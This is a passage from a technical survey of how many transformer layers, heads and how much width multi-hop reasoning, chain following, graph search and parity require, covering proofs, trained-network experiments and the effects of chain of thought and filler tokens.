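| 0 | 0 | a 0 b 1 ? a ? | a | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | a 0 b 1 ? b ? | b | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | a 1 b 0 ? a ? | a | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | a 1 b 0 ? b ? | b | 0 |

The first hop goes from the last question mark to the token after the earlier question mark, which is a or b depending on y. The second hop goes to the token after the earlier occurrence of that letter, and this token is the parity of x and y. No token in the text depends on both bits, so the parity argument applies, and one head can't do two hops. Longer texts of the same kind need one more hop for each additional bit.

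For parity, the limit is exact, because k heads are enough for k bits. For hops, it may be far too low, because the known one-layer solutions need a number of heads that grows exponentially with the number of hops. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open how many are necessary. They also show that $2^n$ heads can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits, with one head for each combination of bits that might all be 1. With enough heads, a layer can therefore compute the function as if looking up the answer in a table, without following a chain.

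Neither limit has much bearing on actual language models. The second applies to a layer with 96 heads only for chains of 97 or more hops, and adding a feedforward network removes it. For parity, one head could average the bits, and the feedforward network could determine from that average whether the number of ones is odd. But both proofs rely on the same restriction, that a single layer can combine only contributions computed at each position without information about what the other positions contain.

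### Memorised facts and the cost of storing them

A network can also learn facts during training. It then doesn't have to join facts from the input, but storing them takes up space in the network. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", with N people and R relations, where each relation maps every person to exactly one other person.

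A single layer is enough for one hop. Each person's input vector holds the answers for all $R$ relations side by side, and a small feedforward network selects the answer for the relation in the question. The width only has to grow in proportion to $R \log N$.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe two networks that take k hops in k layers without written intermediate steps. In the first, the vectors are narrow, and each layer's feedforward network looks up the next person in a table of all facts. With N people and R relations, this takes about $NR$ hidden units per layer, or about a million for 100,000 people and ten relations. In the second, each person's input vector contains the answer to every series of k relations, and the layers only narrow down the choice, one relation at a time. There are $R^k$ such series, which with ten relations is 1,000 for three hops and a million for six, and the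 width has to grow in proportion to $R^k \log N$.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a network without errors can't avoid both costs. If an input vector holds fewer than R bits, the attention and feedforward weights must contain at least on the order of $N \log N$ bits. If it holds more than about $R^k$ bits, the limit on the weights disappears. Between these values, the proof gives only a weak limit of about $N/R^k$ bits. The theorem applies to any number of layers, because it counts the information that the network has to store and not the order of its lookups. If the model writes out each intermediate name, one layer and a width proportional to $R \log N + k$ are enough. (For memorised relations, *AgentVidBench* (2026) also cites a theorem by Yao and colleagues under which any transformer of fixed size fails beyond some number of hops, provided that its attention doesn't depend on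 the query.)

Parallel joining is harder with such questions than with a list of facts. The network could combine the relations "wife of" and "mother of" before using x, but the result would be a table with an entry for each of the N people. In the chain task, joining two facts gives just one longer segment.

### Why k hops need about log k layers

When the facts are in the input, doubling lets a network cover k hops with about $\log_2 k$ layers. Sanford and colleagues also argue that the number of layers must be at least proportional to log k if the number of heads times the width stays below $k^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed ε > 0. Their argument applies to inputs of N tokens where k grows as a fixed power of N, up to about $\sqrt{N}$.

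This lower bound assumes the same conjecture about cycles as the trade-off between depth and width. The conjecture concerns many machines that compute in rounds, each with room for only a small part of the input. In each round, a machine can do any computation on what it holds and then exchange a limited amount of data with the others. According to the conjecture, such machines need a number of rounds proportional to log n to tell one cycle of n points from two cycles of n/2 points.

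The obvious method is again doubling. Each round doubles the stretch of the cycle that each point has information about. A stretch shorter than the smaller cycles looks the same in both cases. No known method needs substantially fewer rounds, though nobody has proved that none exists.

To connect the conjecture with transformers, Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can simulate an attention layer in a constant number of rounds. One group of machines computes each token's query, key and value. Another group has one machine for each pair of tokens, which computes the pair's score. The remaining machines pass on the values and add them up. The machines can therefore simulate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. If a narrow transformer could solve the k-hop task with far fewer than log k layers, the machines could tell the cycles apart in fewer rounds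 than the conjecture allows.

Imitating a transformer takes about N² machines, but a transformer can imitate only procedures that use about N machines. *Fast attention mechanisms* points out that transformers might therefore be strictly more powerful than the machines they are compared with, and that the correspondence is coarse. The lower bound still holds because the conjecture also covers procedures with N² machines, but this makes the conjecture a stronger assumption.

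The bound also barely constrains networks of the size researchers train on this task. Ignoring constants, a network with one head and a width of 512 meets the condition only if k is greater than 512, which requires an input of more than 262,144 tokens. Sanford and colleagues trained networks on inputs of 100 tokens with at most 16 hops. The number of hops these networks could follow doubled with each added layer, as in the construction, but the theorem doesn't explain why they didn't do better.

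### A task in which every step takes a layer

The lower bound in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, by Chen, Peng and Wu, needs no conjecture, but it concerns a harder task than following a chain. The input consists of L tables, and each lookup after the first needs the previous result and an additional argument:

$$i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\, i_\ell)$$

Here $z_{\ell+1}$ is a table, $i_\ell$ is the result so far and $w_\ell$ is the additional argument. The tables come in reverse order, so the network needs the last one first. All the arguments come at the end.

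Doubling fails here because of the additional arguments. The causal mask prevents the positions that hold the tables from reading the arguments, which come later. Those positions could join two tables in advance only by preparing a result for every possible argument, and the task allows too many arguments for that. The query position therefore has to go through the tables one at a time. The bound rules this out for small networks with L layers, but a very small network with L+1 layers is enough.

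Without the causal mask, the number of layers needed falls to the order of log L, because the table positions can then attend to the arguments, select the relevant entries and join them in parallel.

An everyday version would be a text that lists the manager, the assistant and the neighbour of everyone in a company, then asks for the assistant of the neighbour of Ann's manager. The computation at a fact's position can't depend on which relations the question uses, because the question comes later. With three relations and three steps, it could still cover all 27 combinations. The theorem rules this out by allowing an enormous number of options at each step. If the question came before the facts, the mask would no longer be an obstacle.

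In the proof, each table belongs to a different player, and each layer is a round of messages. Players with later parts of the input can receive messages from those with earlier parts, but the earlier players can't keep anything they learn from the later ones. For each round, Chen and colleagues construct a large set of possible tables for the players further back that all lead to the same messages. After L rounds, the last player still can't distinguish two versions of the final table that give different answers.

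The proof depends on the mask. Proving an equally strong lower bound for transformers without a mask would settle a long-standing open question about threshold circuits, whose gates switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. The proven bound also applies only to astronomically long inputs, as the earlier calculation for three layers showed. The proof gives no lower bound for ordinary chains, because a fact in a chain needs no argument from the end of the text. The logarithmic lower bound for the k-hop task still depends on the conjecture.

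### Searching a graph with one, two or more layers

In the chain task, each token leads to at most one other. In a graph, several links can leave the same point, and some lead to dead ends. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) examines how many layers a transformer needs to search a graph for a path to a target. The search is depth-first, meaning it follows one path until it can't continue and then goes back to try another branch. The transformer outputs one point at a time, using one pass for each move.

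A single layer already has trouble finding where one link leads. The input lists every link as two tokens, its start and its end, and then gives the current point. To find the right link, the network has to match the current point with a start and then read the end next to it. In the first layer, the vector at the end of a link contains nothing about its start, so the last position can't select an end by where its link begins. The last position must therefore receive enough information to recover the end of any link. Ma and Sojoudi prove that, for M links, the number of heads times the width times the precision must be at least proportional to M. In a graph of N points where a large share of all pairs are linked, this bound is proportional to N².

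With two layers, on the order of $N \log N$ bits are enough. The first layer copies the start of each link to its end, using the same adjacent-position matching as in the chain task. In the second layer, one head finds all links that leave the current point, adds up where they lead and subtracts the points that the search has already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the point from which the search first reached the current point, so the network goes back only if it can't move forward. Ignoring constants, the requirement for 1,000 points falls from a million bits to about 10,000. It can't fall below about 1,000 bits, because the network needs at least one bit per point to record which points it has visited.

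These figures measure how much information attention can deliver to one position, not the number of weights. Ma and Sojoudi don't claim that the two-layer network has fewer weights or runs faster.

Further layers let the network look ahead before each move. For k ≥ 3 layers, Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer with a look-ahead of

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. This is two steps with three layers, five with five layers and 129 with ten. The first layer assembles the links, the second collects the neighbours of each point, and the last one chooses the move. Each of the k−3 layers in between doubles the distance, just as joined segments double in length.

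The doubling still works when the graph branches because each position stores a set of points instead of an ordered segment. Its vector has one coordinate for each point in the graph, showing whether that point is within range. This takes a width proportional to N, regardless of how many paths lead to a point. The construction uses attention without a causal mask, so a link's position can also attend to links later in the list.

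A longer look-ahead doesn't guarantee a short search. Before each move, the network checks which unvisited neighbours have the target within range and goes to the lowest-numbered one, even if another is closer to the target. If none has the target within range, the network continues with an ordinary depth-first search, which can take it a long way in the wrong direction. Ma and Sojoudi therefore don't claim an exponential speedup in the worst case. They checked all their theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

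### Does every hop need its own layer?

Many researchers assume that k hops take k layers. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* infers this from the fact that attention works in rounds. *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a theorem. According to the theorem, if k grows with the size of the input, the number of layers must be at least proportional to k, even if every position can attend to every other.

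In their formal proof, Petersen and colleagues add k copies to the original graph and let each link lead from one copy to the next. This turns a k-hop question into one about whether two points are connected. They argue that connectivity needs "super-constant depth", meaning that no fixed number of layers is enough for all inputs, and conclude that k hops need a number of layers proportional to k.

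This conclusion doesn't follow, because ruling out constant depth shows only that the number of layers must grow without bound as k grows, not how fast. It could grow like the base-2 logarithm of k, which is only about 20 for a million hops, or like k itself, which would require a million layers.

The proof has two other gaps. First, it shows that a network that solves connectivity could also answer k-hop questions, so k-hop questions are no harder than connectivity. Showing that they are at least as hard would require turning connectivity questions into k-hop questions. Second, the proof relies on connectivity needing more than constant depth. Petersen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Sanford and colleagues for this, but Sanford and colleagues' 2024 lower bound for connectivity still assumes the conjecture about cycles.

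Petersen and colleagues also give a more intuitive argument that a transformer can follow a chain in fewer layers than it has hops, because all positions collect information in parallel. Suppose the chain is A→B→C→D→E, and each position finds its direct successor in the first layer. After the second layer, the position of A has information up to C, and the position of C has information up to E. In the third layer, A can read from C directly and reach E, four hops away, whereas adding one hop per layer would only reach D.

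| Layers | Reach from A if positions read only from their neighbours | Reach from A if they can read from any position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 |

The reach is one step longer than in the chain task because the first layer finds A's first link at A's own position. Petersen and colleagues' example chain ends at D, which takes three layers to reach in either case, so the chain is one hop too short to show the difference.

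The middle column correctly describes their own network, which has a mask that lets each position read only from itself and its direct neighbours in the graph. Besides itself, A can then read only from B, whose information never extends more than one hop beyond A's own. The limit of one hop per layer comes from this mask, not from attention in general.

Their experiments don't test the claim about depth either. On three-hop questions about films, a three-layer network answered 12.9% correctly without the mask and 85.4% with it. Petersen and colleagues think this confirms their theory, since the mask enforces one hop per layer. But the network without the mask got only 0.8% of the two-hop questions right, although it had a layer to spare, so too few layers can't have been the reason. Graphormer, a transformer that also takes the graph's structure as input but can attend to all positions, reached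 93.3% on three hops, slightly more than the 92.6% of their full model. The results are good evidence that a network benefits from information about the links, and Petersen and colleagues' main conclusion doesn't depend on the theorem.

Some other designs do need about one layer per hop. A recurrent network reads the text from left to right and carries a summary of limited size, so a position can't fetch a vector from an arbitrary place in the text. Sanford and colleagues prove that, for a text of $N$ tokens, such a network needs at least $k$ layers for $k$ hops, or a width at least proportional to $N/k^6$. Two kinds of transformer that save work on long texts also need either $k$ layers or much more computation. Performer replaces the attention weights with an approximation that takes less computation, and Longformer lets most positions read only from a window around them and from a few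 selected tokens. These proofs, too, concern very long inputs. For ten hops, $N/k^6$ exceeds 1 only if the text has more than a million tokens.

State-space models, a newer type of recurrent network, have the same limitation. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) considers the task of applying K functions in turn, each given as a table with N entries. If the model has L layers and K − L is odd and at least 3, it has to pass along an amount of information at least proportional to $N/((L+1)K^2)$. With K+1 layers, each layer needs to carry only one number. As the model reads a function's table, one layer compares the entries with the result so far, and the next layer keeps the one that matches.

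## What small trained networks learn

The constructions and limits so far concern weights that a network could have. Training starts from random weights and gradually changes them to reduce errors on a set of examples, and it may never reach the weights that a proof describes. Researchers have trained small networks on chains, hops and trees to see which methods training finds.

### Accuracy from one step to five

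Tian and colleagues tested the propagation rules on networks with two and three layers, each trained on one fixed number of steps. They used the same set-up as in their experiments on width, with one attention head per layer and different facts for training and testing. The three-layer networks got 1.2 million examples for three steps, 6 million for four and 30 million for five. The researchers used a tenth of each set as test questions.

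| Layers | Steps | Test accuracy | Orders in which the rules allow an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | all |
| 2 | 2 | 8.4% | none |
| 3 | 3 | 99.6% | all |
| 3 | 4 | 46.1% | one in three |
| 3 | 5 | 25.1% | none |

Random guessing gives a baseline for the low scores. The inputs for the two-layer networks and for the four-step questions had twelve facts and a query token. If the facts form a single chain, the chain contains 13 different tokens, so picking one at random is right 7.7% of the time. The two-layer network scored barely higher than that on two-step questions.

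The network failed even though it was wide enough to get around the rules. With 1,024 coordinates for 25 tokens, one position could have gathered the whole input, and its feedforward network could then have followed the chain. Training either didn't find such a feedforward network or found one that works only on the training facts. The test measures accuracy only on new facts, so it doesn't show which happened.

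### Four steps: 90% in one order, 20% in another

Under the rules, four steps fit into three layers only if the third fact on the chain comes after both the second and the fourth. Tian and colleagues sorted a sample of test questions by whether they met this condition. The network correctly answered about 90% of the questions that met it and about 20% of the others.

The network could get those 20% right without following the chain. Even in an unfavourable order, the query position has the three tokens after the query token in the chain and the three before it, where they exist, and none of these can be the answer. If the query token is equally likely to be at any of the nine places with at least four steps ahead, a random choice among the remaining tokens is right about 15% of the time, only slightly less often than the network.

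The accuracies of 90% on favourable orders and 20% on the others roughly fit the overall accuracy too. A third of the orders are favourable, which gives an expected overall accuracy of 43%, close to the reported 46.1%. The training curve in the paper's appendix fits less well, because it levels off between 35% and 40%. The test set had about 600,000 questions, so chance can't explain a difference of six points or more from the reported accuracy if both were measured on the same network. The figures may come from different training runs. Even so, the gap between 90% and 20% is so large that the order almost certainly affects accuracy.

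The five-step result is harder to reconcile with the rules. No order lets three layers reach five steps, so the network should have to guess. With twelve facts, an informed guess would be right about 16% of the time, but the network scored 25.1%. Tian and colleagues count the fall from 46.1% to 25.1% as support for the limit. The fall is in the predicted direction, but the network did better on five-step questions than on four-step questions in an unfavourable order. It had five times as many training examples, and its feedforward networks may have learned to do a little of the chain-following, which the rules leave out. Sorting the five-step questions by order might show where the extra correct answers come from.

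### Blocking one connection at a time

Accuracy alone doesn't show which route information takes through the network, so Tian and colleagues took a question the network answered correctly and blocked connections one at a time, restoring each before blocking the next. Each connection was either an attention link between two positions or the residual connection that carries a position's own vector into the next layer. If blocking a connection made the answer wrong, they marked that connection as critical.

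They show the result for two inputs with the same chain, whose second, third and fourth facts are 59→67, 67→74 and 74→42. In the first input, 67→74 comes after both of its neighbours in the chain, and the critical connections form the predicted route, in which the position of 67→74 reads from the positions of the other two facts and the query position then reads from it. In the second input, 67→74 comes too early, and the critical connections show no clear pattern.

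This is stronger evidence than accuracy because it ties the effect of the order to the join at the middle fact, but it covers only two inputs. Blocking one connection at a time also misses information that arrives by two routes, since either route can make up for losing the other.

### Networks that learn to double

The three-layer networks can show only the first gain over linear reasoning. The k-hop task makes it easier to see whether the reach keeps doubling with more layers. Sanford and colleagues trained networks with two to six layers on this task. Each input began with a number k from 0 to 16, followed by 99 letters from an alphabet of four, with no letter twice in a row. Each network had to handle every k and give the result for every position in the text. Training took 100,000 steps with 32 new texts each, or 3.2 million texts in total. The smaller networks had a width of 128, four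 heads per layer and at most 1.2 million parameters, and a laptop was enough to train them.

With two layers, the network learned a single hop and got at least 10% of the answers wrong for longer paths. Three layers kept the error below 1% for one and two hops. Four layers did well up to four hops, five layers up to eight, and six layers up to 16, the largest number in the test. A network with L layers thus handled up to $2^{L-2}$ hops. The paper's theorem covers up to $2^{L-1}-1$ hops, and $2^{L-2}$ is the largest power of two in that range.

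Sanford and colleagues also examined which positions the attention heads attend to. For each number of hops j, they measured how closely each head matched a pattern in which every position attends to the position j hops away. The table compares the construction with the best-matching heads they picked out in the six-layer network, for one text with k = 16.

| Layer | Pointer doubling reads from | Trained network reads from |
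|---|---|---|
| 1 | the token just before | the token just before |
| 2 | 1 hop away | 1 hop away |
| 3 | 1 hop away | 1 hop away |
| 4 | 2 hops away | 2 hops away |
| 5 | 4 hops away | 3 hops away |
| 6 | 8 hops away | 8 hops away |

Only the fifth layer differs. The other three heads in each layer may supply what this head misses. The four-layer network does the same on four-hop questions, with heads that attend one hop away in the second and third layers and two hops away in the fourth.

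The construction is for a single k, while the trained networks must work for whichever k appears at the start of the input. In the six-layer network, one head in the last layer attends one, three, five or seven hops away, depending on k. This pattern does not fully form when a network has too few layers. The four-layer network got 61% of 16-hop questions wrong. One of its second-layer heads still attended one hop away, but no head in a later layer clearly matched any number of hops.

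Sanford and colleagues didn't block connections, so the match between heads and hops is only a correlation. But the accuracy limits are independent evidence for the same method, and both results would be unlikely if the networks were doing something else.

### Correct answers beyond the limit

The four-layer network scores 39% on 16 hops, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four letters. Tian and colleagues suggest that the order of the facts may explain such results. In some texts, the facts might happen to be in an order that lets positions gather more information than doubling allows.

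That explanation works for the chain task but not for the k-hop task. A favourable order helps because a position can take in segments from both sides, but in the k-hop task the causal mask always hides one side.

Sanford and colleagues offer two other reasons, which fit better. The vectors are wide, so a single position could hold much of the text. The alphabet is also small, which keeps the hops short. With four letters and no immediate repeats, a letter comes back after four positions on average, so a hop goes back only about three positions and four hops typically stay within about a dozen letters. Training with a larger alphabet or narrower vectors would show how much of the additional accuracy depends on these two factors.

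### Climbing a tree from several places at once

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a network that combines linear reasoning with joining. The network has to find the path from the root to a given leaf in a binary tree, in which each node has at most two children. Each tree has 16 nodes. The input lists its 15 links in shuffled order, then the goal leaf, then the root. The network outputs the path one node per pass. If the root has two children, the first move depends on which branch leads to the goal, so the network has to work out much of the path before it writes anything.

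The network had six layers with one attention head each and a width of 128. After training on 150,000 trees, it was 99.7% accurate on 15,000 new ones.

The network works upward from the goal, along a path that has no branches because each node has only one parent. In the first layer, attention copies the first token of each link to the position of the second, and copies the goal to the last position. Each later layer can then find the link that ends at the current node and fetch its start. Brinkmann and colleagues call an attention head that does this a deduction head, and it works like an induction head in reverse. Six layers allow five such steps, the same L−1 as linear reasoning on the chain task.

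To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the head should fetch the same node from both. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should not affect performance. For paths of up to five links, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

Paths in these trees can have up to 15 links. On longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores the results at positions whose own tokens it doesn't need, such as commas. Suppose the last position has climbed from the goal G through C to B, while a comma's position holds the path from B through E to A. The two paths share B, so the last position can read the whole second path and move up two levels in one layer. Parallel reasoning joins segments in the same way, but here the segments are stored at spare positions. The chain task has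 no spare positions, because every token before the query token belongs to a fact.

Two tests support the existence of these stored paths. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the paths from the vectors after the fourth layer, and it reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false links, of 93%. This shows that the vectors contain the paths, but not that the network uses them. To test whether it does, they replaced the vectors at the spare positions with vectors from other trees. This made no difference to the output for paths of up to four links and very little for five, but changed it considerably for longer paths.

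Besides the stored paths, a heuristic in the last two layers helps the network on long paths. These layers find the children of the current node and favour those that aren't leaves. A leaf can't be on the way to a more distant goal, and trees with long paths have few branches, so this guess is often right.

Parallel reasoning with doubling in every layer would cover 31 steps in six layers, twice the longest possible path. So the trained network had enough layers to avoid guessing. It used most of them to climb the tree one level at a time in several places, and began joining the paths only in the last layers. Brinkmann and colleagues examined only inputs that list the links from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. They report that other orders seem to lead to similar mechanisms at different spare positions.

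### The same tree with fewer layers

Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated this experiment after finding two problems with it. The original program scored each node separately instead of the whole path. Its node numbering also gave away information, because any child of a node off the main path had a higher number than its parent. With both problems fixed, a six-layer network still reached 99.9%, and they confirmed the earlier account of how it climbs the tree. They note that how it merges paths is still not fully understood.

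They distinguish vertical reasoning, which happens across the layers before the first output token, from horizontal reasoning, which builds on the tokens the network has already written. A two-layer transformer without feedforward networks can do little vertical reasoning. It scored only 54% when it had to write the path from the root to the leaf, but 99.7% when it wrote the same path from the leaf to the root, after two passes through the training data. Going from leaf to root, each next node is the parent of the one just written, so the network can find it with a single lookup.

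### When training fails despite enough layers

Maltoni and Ferrara also studied a task similar to the chain task but with a yes-or-no answer. The input gives five implications in shuffled order, such as A→B and D→E, and asks whether another one, such as A→F, follows from them. In half of the examples, the chain is broken somewhere.

When the training examples included the chain written out in the correct order before the verdict, two layers without feedforward networks were enough. After training on 3,072 examples, the network answered nearly all new questions correctly, although only about a fifth of the training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data. When the examples contained only the verdict, a network with six layers and eight heads per layer memorised nearly all of its training data, up to 150,000 examples, but did no better than chance on new questions. Six layers allow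 five steps even with linear reasoning, so the network was deep enough, but it didn't learn the method.

Written steps aren't always necessary, though. Tian and colleagues' three-layer networks learned to take three steps when trained only on final answers. They had eight times as many examples as this six-layer network, and each answer was one of many tokens instead of a yes or no, so each example carried more information about the chain. Maltoni and Ferrara's results don't show which of these differences matters more.

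Networks trained only on verdicts sometimes scored well by using clues in the data. In an earlier version of the data, only the inputs with a broken chain contained an additional letter. A two-layer network learned to count the distinct letters, and Maltoni and Ferrara found no induction heads in it. In the tree task, the original numbering provided a similar clue. A six-layer network that only had to say whether the leaf was reachable from the root got 80% to 90% right with that clue and 50% to 60% without it.

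### Easy cases first

The six-layer network did learn to find paths in trees when it had to write them out. This is puzzling at first, because the network has to find the right branch before it has written anything, so the written path doesn't help with the first move. Maltoni and Ferrara tracked which answers the network got right during training. After the first pass through the data, it was much better at nodes close to the goal than at those far from it, and it completely solved only very short paths. After ten passes, it handled long paths reliably too.

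They conclude that the written paths act as a curriculum, in which training moves from easy cases to hard ones. The last node of a path takes hardly any search, the one before it takes a little more, and so on back to the first move. One example therefore contains questions of varying difficulty, and a network can build on what it has learned from the easy ones, whereas a verdict gives it only the hardest question.

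The k-hop networks of Sanford and colleagues had a similar advantage, because each was trained on every number of hops from 0 to 16. A network that can already take two hops needs only one more lookup to take four. The forum experimenter's attempts to train one composition step per layer also suggest that mixing lengths helps, since they included both short and long compositions. In each of these experiments, though, other factors could also have helped.

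*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories about transformers with what trained networks do, including on tasks with one, two and three hops. The networks had four layers, a width of 256 and four heads per layer, and were trained on up to 65,536 examples for each task and input size. A task counted as learned if the best of five runs kept an accuracy of at least 90% as the input grew, in most cases to a size of 256. Accuracy was scaled so that guessing scores 0%.

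One hop passed this test, but two and three hops did not. Sanford and colleagues had shown that four layers are enough for two and three hops, both by construction and by training networks half as wide.

The reason is probably that Sanford and colleagues trained their networks on texts covering all numbers of hops together, whereas Altabaa and colleagues treated each number of hops as a separate task. A network trained only on three-hop questions isn't rewarded for learning to take one hop. The number of examples probably isn't the reason, because Sanford and colleagues' networks came close to their unlimited-data results with only 1,000 or 3,000 texts. (With so little data, deeper networks did better than shallow ones.) The two experiments also differ in their longest inputs and in how the networks represent positions, which could also matter. A direct test would train the same network once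 with a mixture of hops and once without.

In another experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on inputs up to size 32 and tested them on inputs up to eight times that size. At least one network again succeeded on the one-hop task, so it had learned a lookup that doesn't depend on the length of the text. They tried three network sizes and nine ways of representing positions, but no combination worked on the longer inputs when the task took two or three hops.

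Six of the seven theories make a prediction about hops, and five of those six classify one, two and three hops as easy. The exception is C-RASP, a programming language that describes attention as counting. It classifies all three as hard because it can't look up a token by its content. This prediction is correct for two and three hops, but the trained networks can do one hop, which takes a single lookup, so an inability to look up tokens can't explain why two and three hops are hard.

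One of the five theories is the model of machines exchanging messages in rounds, which Sanford and colleagues use for their lower bound. It classes a task as easy if a fixed number of rounds is enough, and it puts no limit on what a machine can compute within a round. Its predictions matched the outcome for only 10 of the 19 tasks that Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on. Across all five theories, predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy. Altabaa and colleagues explain that a prediction that a task is easy usually rests on hand-constructed weights, which training may not find.

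## Adding sequential stages: written reasoning, filler tokens and repeated layers

A network that has too few layers for a question, or enough layers but no method for using them, can run the same layers more than once. Chain of thought does this through text. The model writes one token in each pass, and that token enters at layer 1 in the next pass, like the rest of the input.

### Two layers for any number of steps

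Two layers can follow one step of a chain, because the first assembles the facts and the second looks up the one that begins with the query token. Wang and colleagues point out that with chain of thought, the same two layers are enough for any number of steps. In the eleven-token example, 1 2 6 3 2 4 3 5 4 6 4, three steps from 4 lead to 5. A single pass needs three layers for this with parallel reasoning and four with linear reasoning. A two-layer network needs three passes:

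| Pass | Last token | Fact that the second layer finds | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (position 11) | 4→6 at position 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 (position 12) | 6→3 at position 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 (position 13) | 3→5 at position 8 | 5 |

In a single pass, linear reasoning needs a new buffer and a new query-key matrix for every step. If the network instead writes down the 6, that token gets its own position and starts there as a plain [6], just as the query token started as a plain [4]. The same condition, $M_2W_1^\top = I$, therefore covers every step. Wang and colleagues call this buffer reuse. Buffer reuse also reduces the width the network needs, because no position has to hold more than about four items, however long the chain is.

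Writing out each step takes longer because the passes have to run one after another, so k steps take k passes. A deeper network can use fewer passes by covering several steps before it writes. With four layers and parallel reasoning, seven steps fit into one pass, so a chain of 28 steps takes four passes instead of 28. Wang and colleagues consider this combination of written reasoning and several steps per pass ideal.

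Only the written token carries information from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next. This is enough for a chain, because the next step depends only on the current token.

### Filler tokens add positions but no stages

If dots replace the intermediate tokens, they can't carry a result back to layer 1, because they are the same whatever the network has computed. A dot's position can attend to earlier positions, but in layer 3 it reads their outputs from layer 2, as every other position does. The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* concludes that a network with n layers gets n layers of processing, whatever path the information takes. In the two-layer network above, adding any number of dots after the 4 would not get it past 6.

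Filler tokens do provide room for parallel work. The post cites an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which a small network had to check whether any of up to 364 triples of numbers added up to zero. The network had only six attention heads, but it could spread the triples across the filler positions and collect the result at the end. It needed specially designed training examples to learn this.

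*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that filler tokens can also undo the effect of the causal mask without adding layers. For an input of n tokens and a network of L layers, the construction appends L blocks of n filler tokens. In each layer, every block reads only from the block before it, which lies entirely to its left, so it has access to the whole input. In theory, this would help with the chain task because each fact could join its neighbours on both sides, and segments would triple in length in every layer, whatever the order of the facts. Three layers would then cover four steps in every order instead of in one order out of three, but segments still could not grow more than threefold per layer.

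### What pause tokens add at a fixed depth

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are made of layers of logic gates. "Pause token" is another name for a filler token. The class $\mathsf{AC}^0$ contains the functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length. The larger class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ also allows gates that check whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1.

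The theorem covers transformers with a fixed number of layers, a fixed number of bits per coordinate and a width that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Without pause tokens, these transformers can compute only some of the functions in $\mathsf{AC}^0$. If the number of pause tokens can grow polynomially with the input length, they can compute exactly the functions in $\mathsf{AC}^0$.

In the construction, each pause token represents a gate or a wire of the circuit. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. The first copies earlier results to the wires, and the second combines them at the gates. Without pause tokens, the transformer has only one position per input token, so a circuit whose size grows as one fixed power of the input length can simulate it. Some functions in $\mathsf{AC}^0$ require larger circuits, so the transformer cannot compute them without pause tokens.

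This separation allows different weights for each input length. If one efficient procedure has to generate all the weights, London and Kanade's proof requires even more pause tokens. If the number of bits per coordinate grows logarithmically with the input length, transformers with pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved that they need pause tokens to do so.

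Pause tokens can't replace layers, at least when each number is stored with a fixed number of bits. London and Kanade prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that for any number of layers, some deeper transformer can compute functions that no transformer with that many layers can, even if both have pause tokens. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that what transformers with filler tokens can compute depends mainly on precision and depth, and that growing the width beyond the logarithm of the input length doesn't let them compute anything more.

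### Learning parity with pause tokens

London and Kanade also trained a two-layer network with four heads per layer to decide whether a row of 20 to 300 bits contains an odd number of ones. Pause tokens allow a simple method. In the first layer, the j-th pause position computes $t_j$, which is 1 if the row has at least j ones and 0 otherwise. In the second, the last position computes

$$t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - t_4 + \dots$$

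With three ones, this gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it gives 0.

With the causal mask and no pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Without the mask, accuracy stayed nearly perfect until 200 bits, and with the mask and one pause token per bit, it was even better. London and Kanade conclude that the mask causes part of the difficulty because it lets only the last position read the whole row, and that separate positions for intermediate results also help.

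No version beat guessing when trained only on the final answer. The networks also had to learn intermediate results, which differed between versions. The pause positions learned the values $t_j$, while the masked network without pause tokens learned the parity of the bits up to each position. That may be harder to learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the additional positions. One head and a feedforward network can in principle compute parity, so pause tokens may have made parity easier to learn without being necessary for computing it.

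### Filler tokens in large models

Some large models benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 small systems of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for a value such as 3da − 79. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler before the question didn't help on their tasks, which is expected because the mask prevents those positions from attending to the question.

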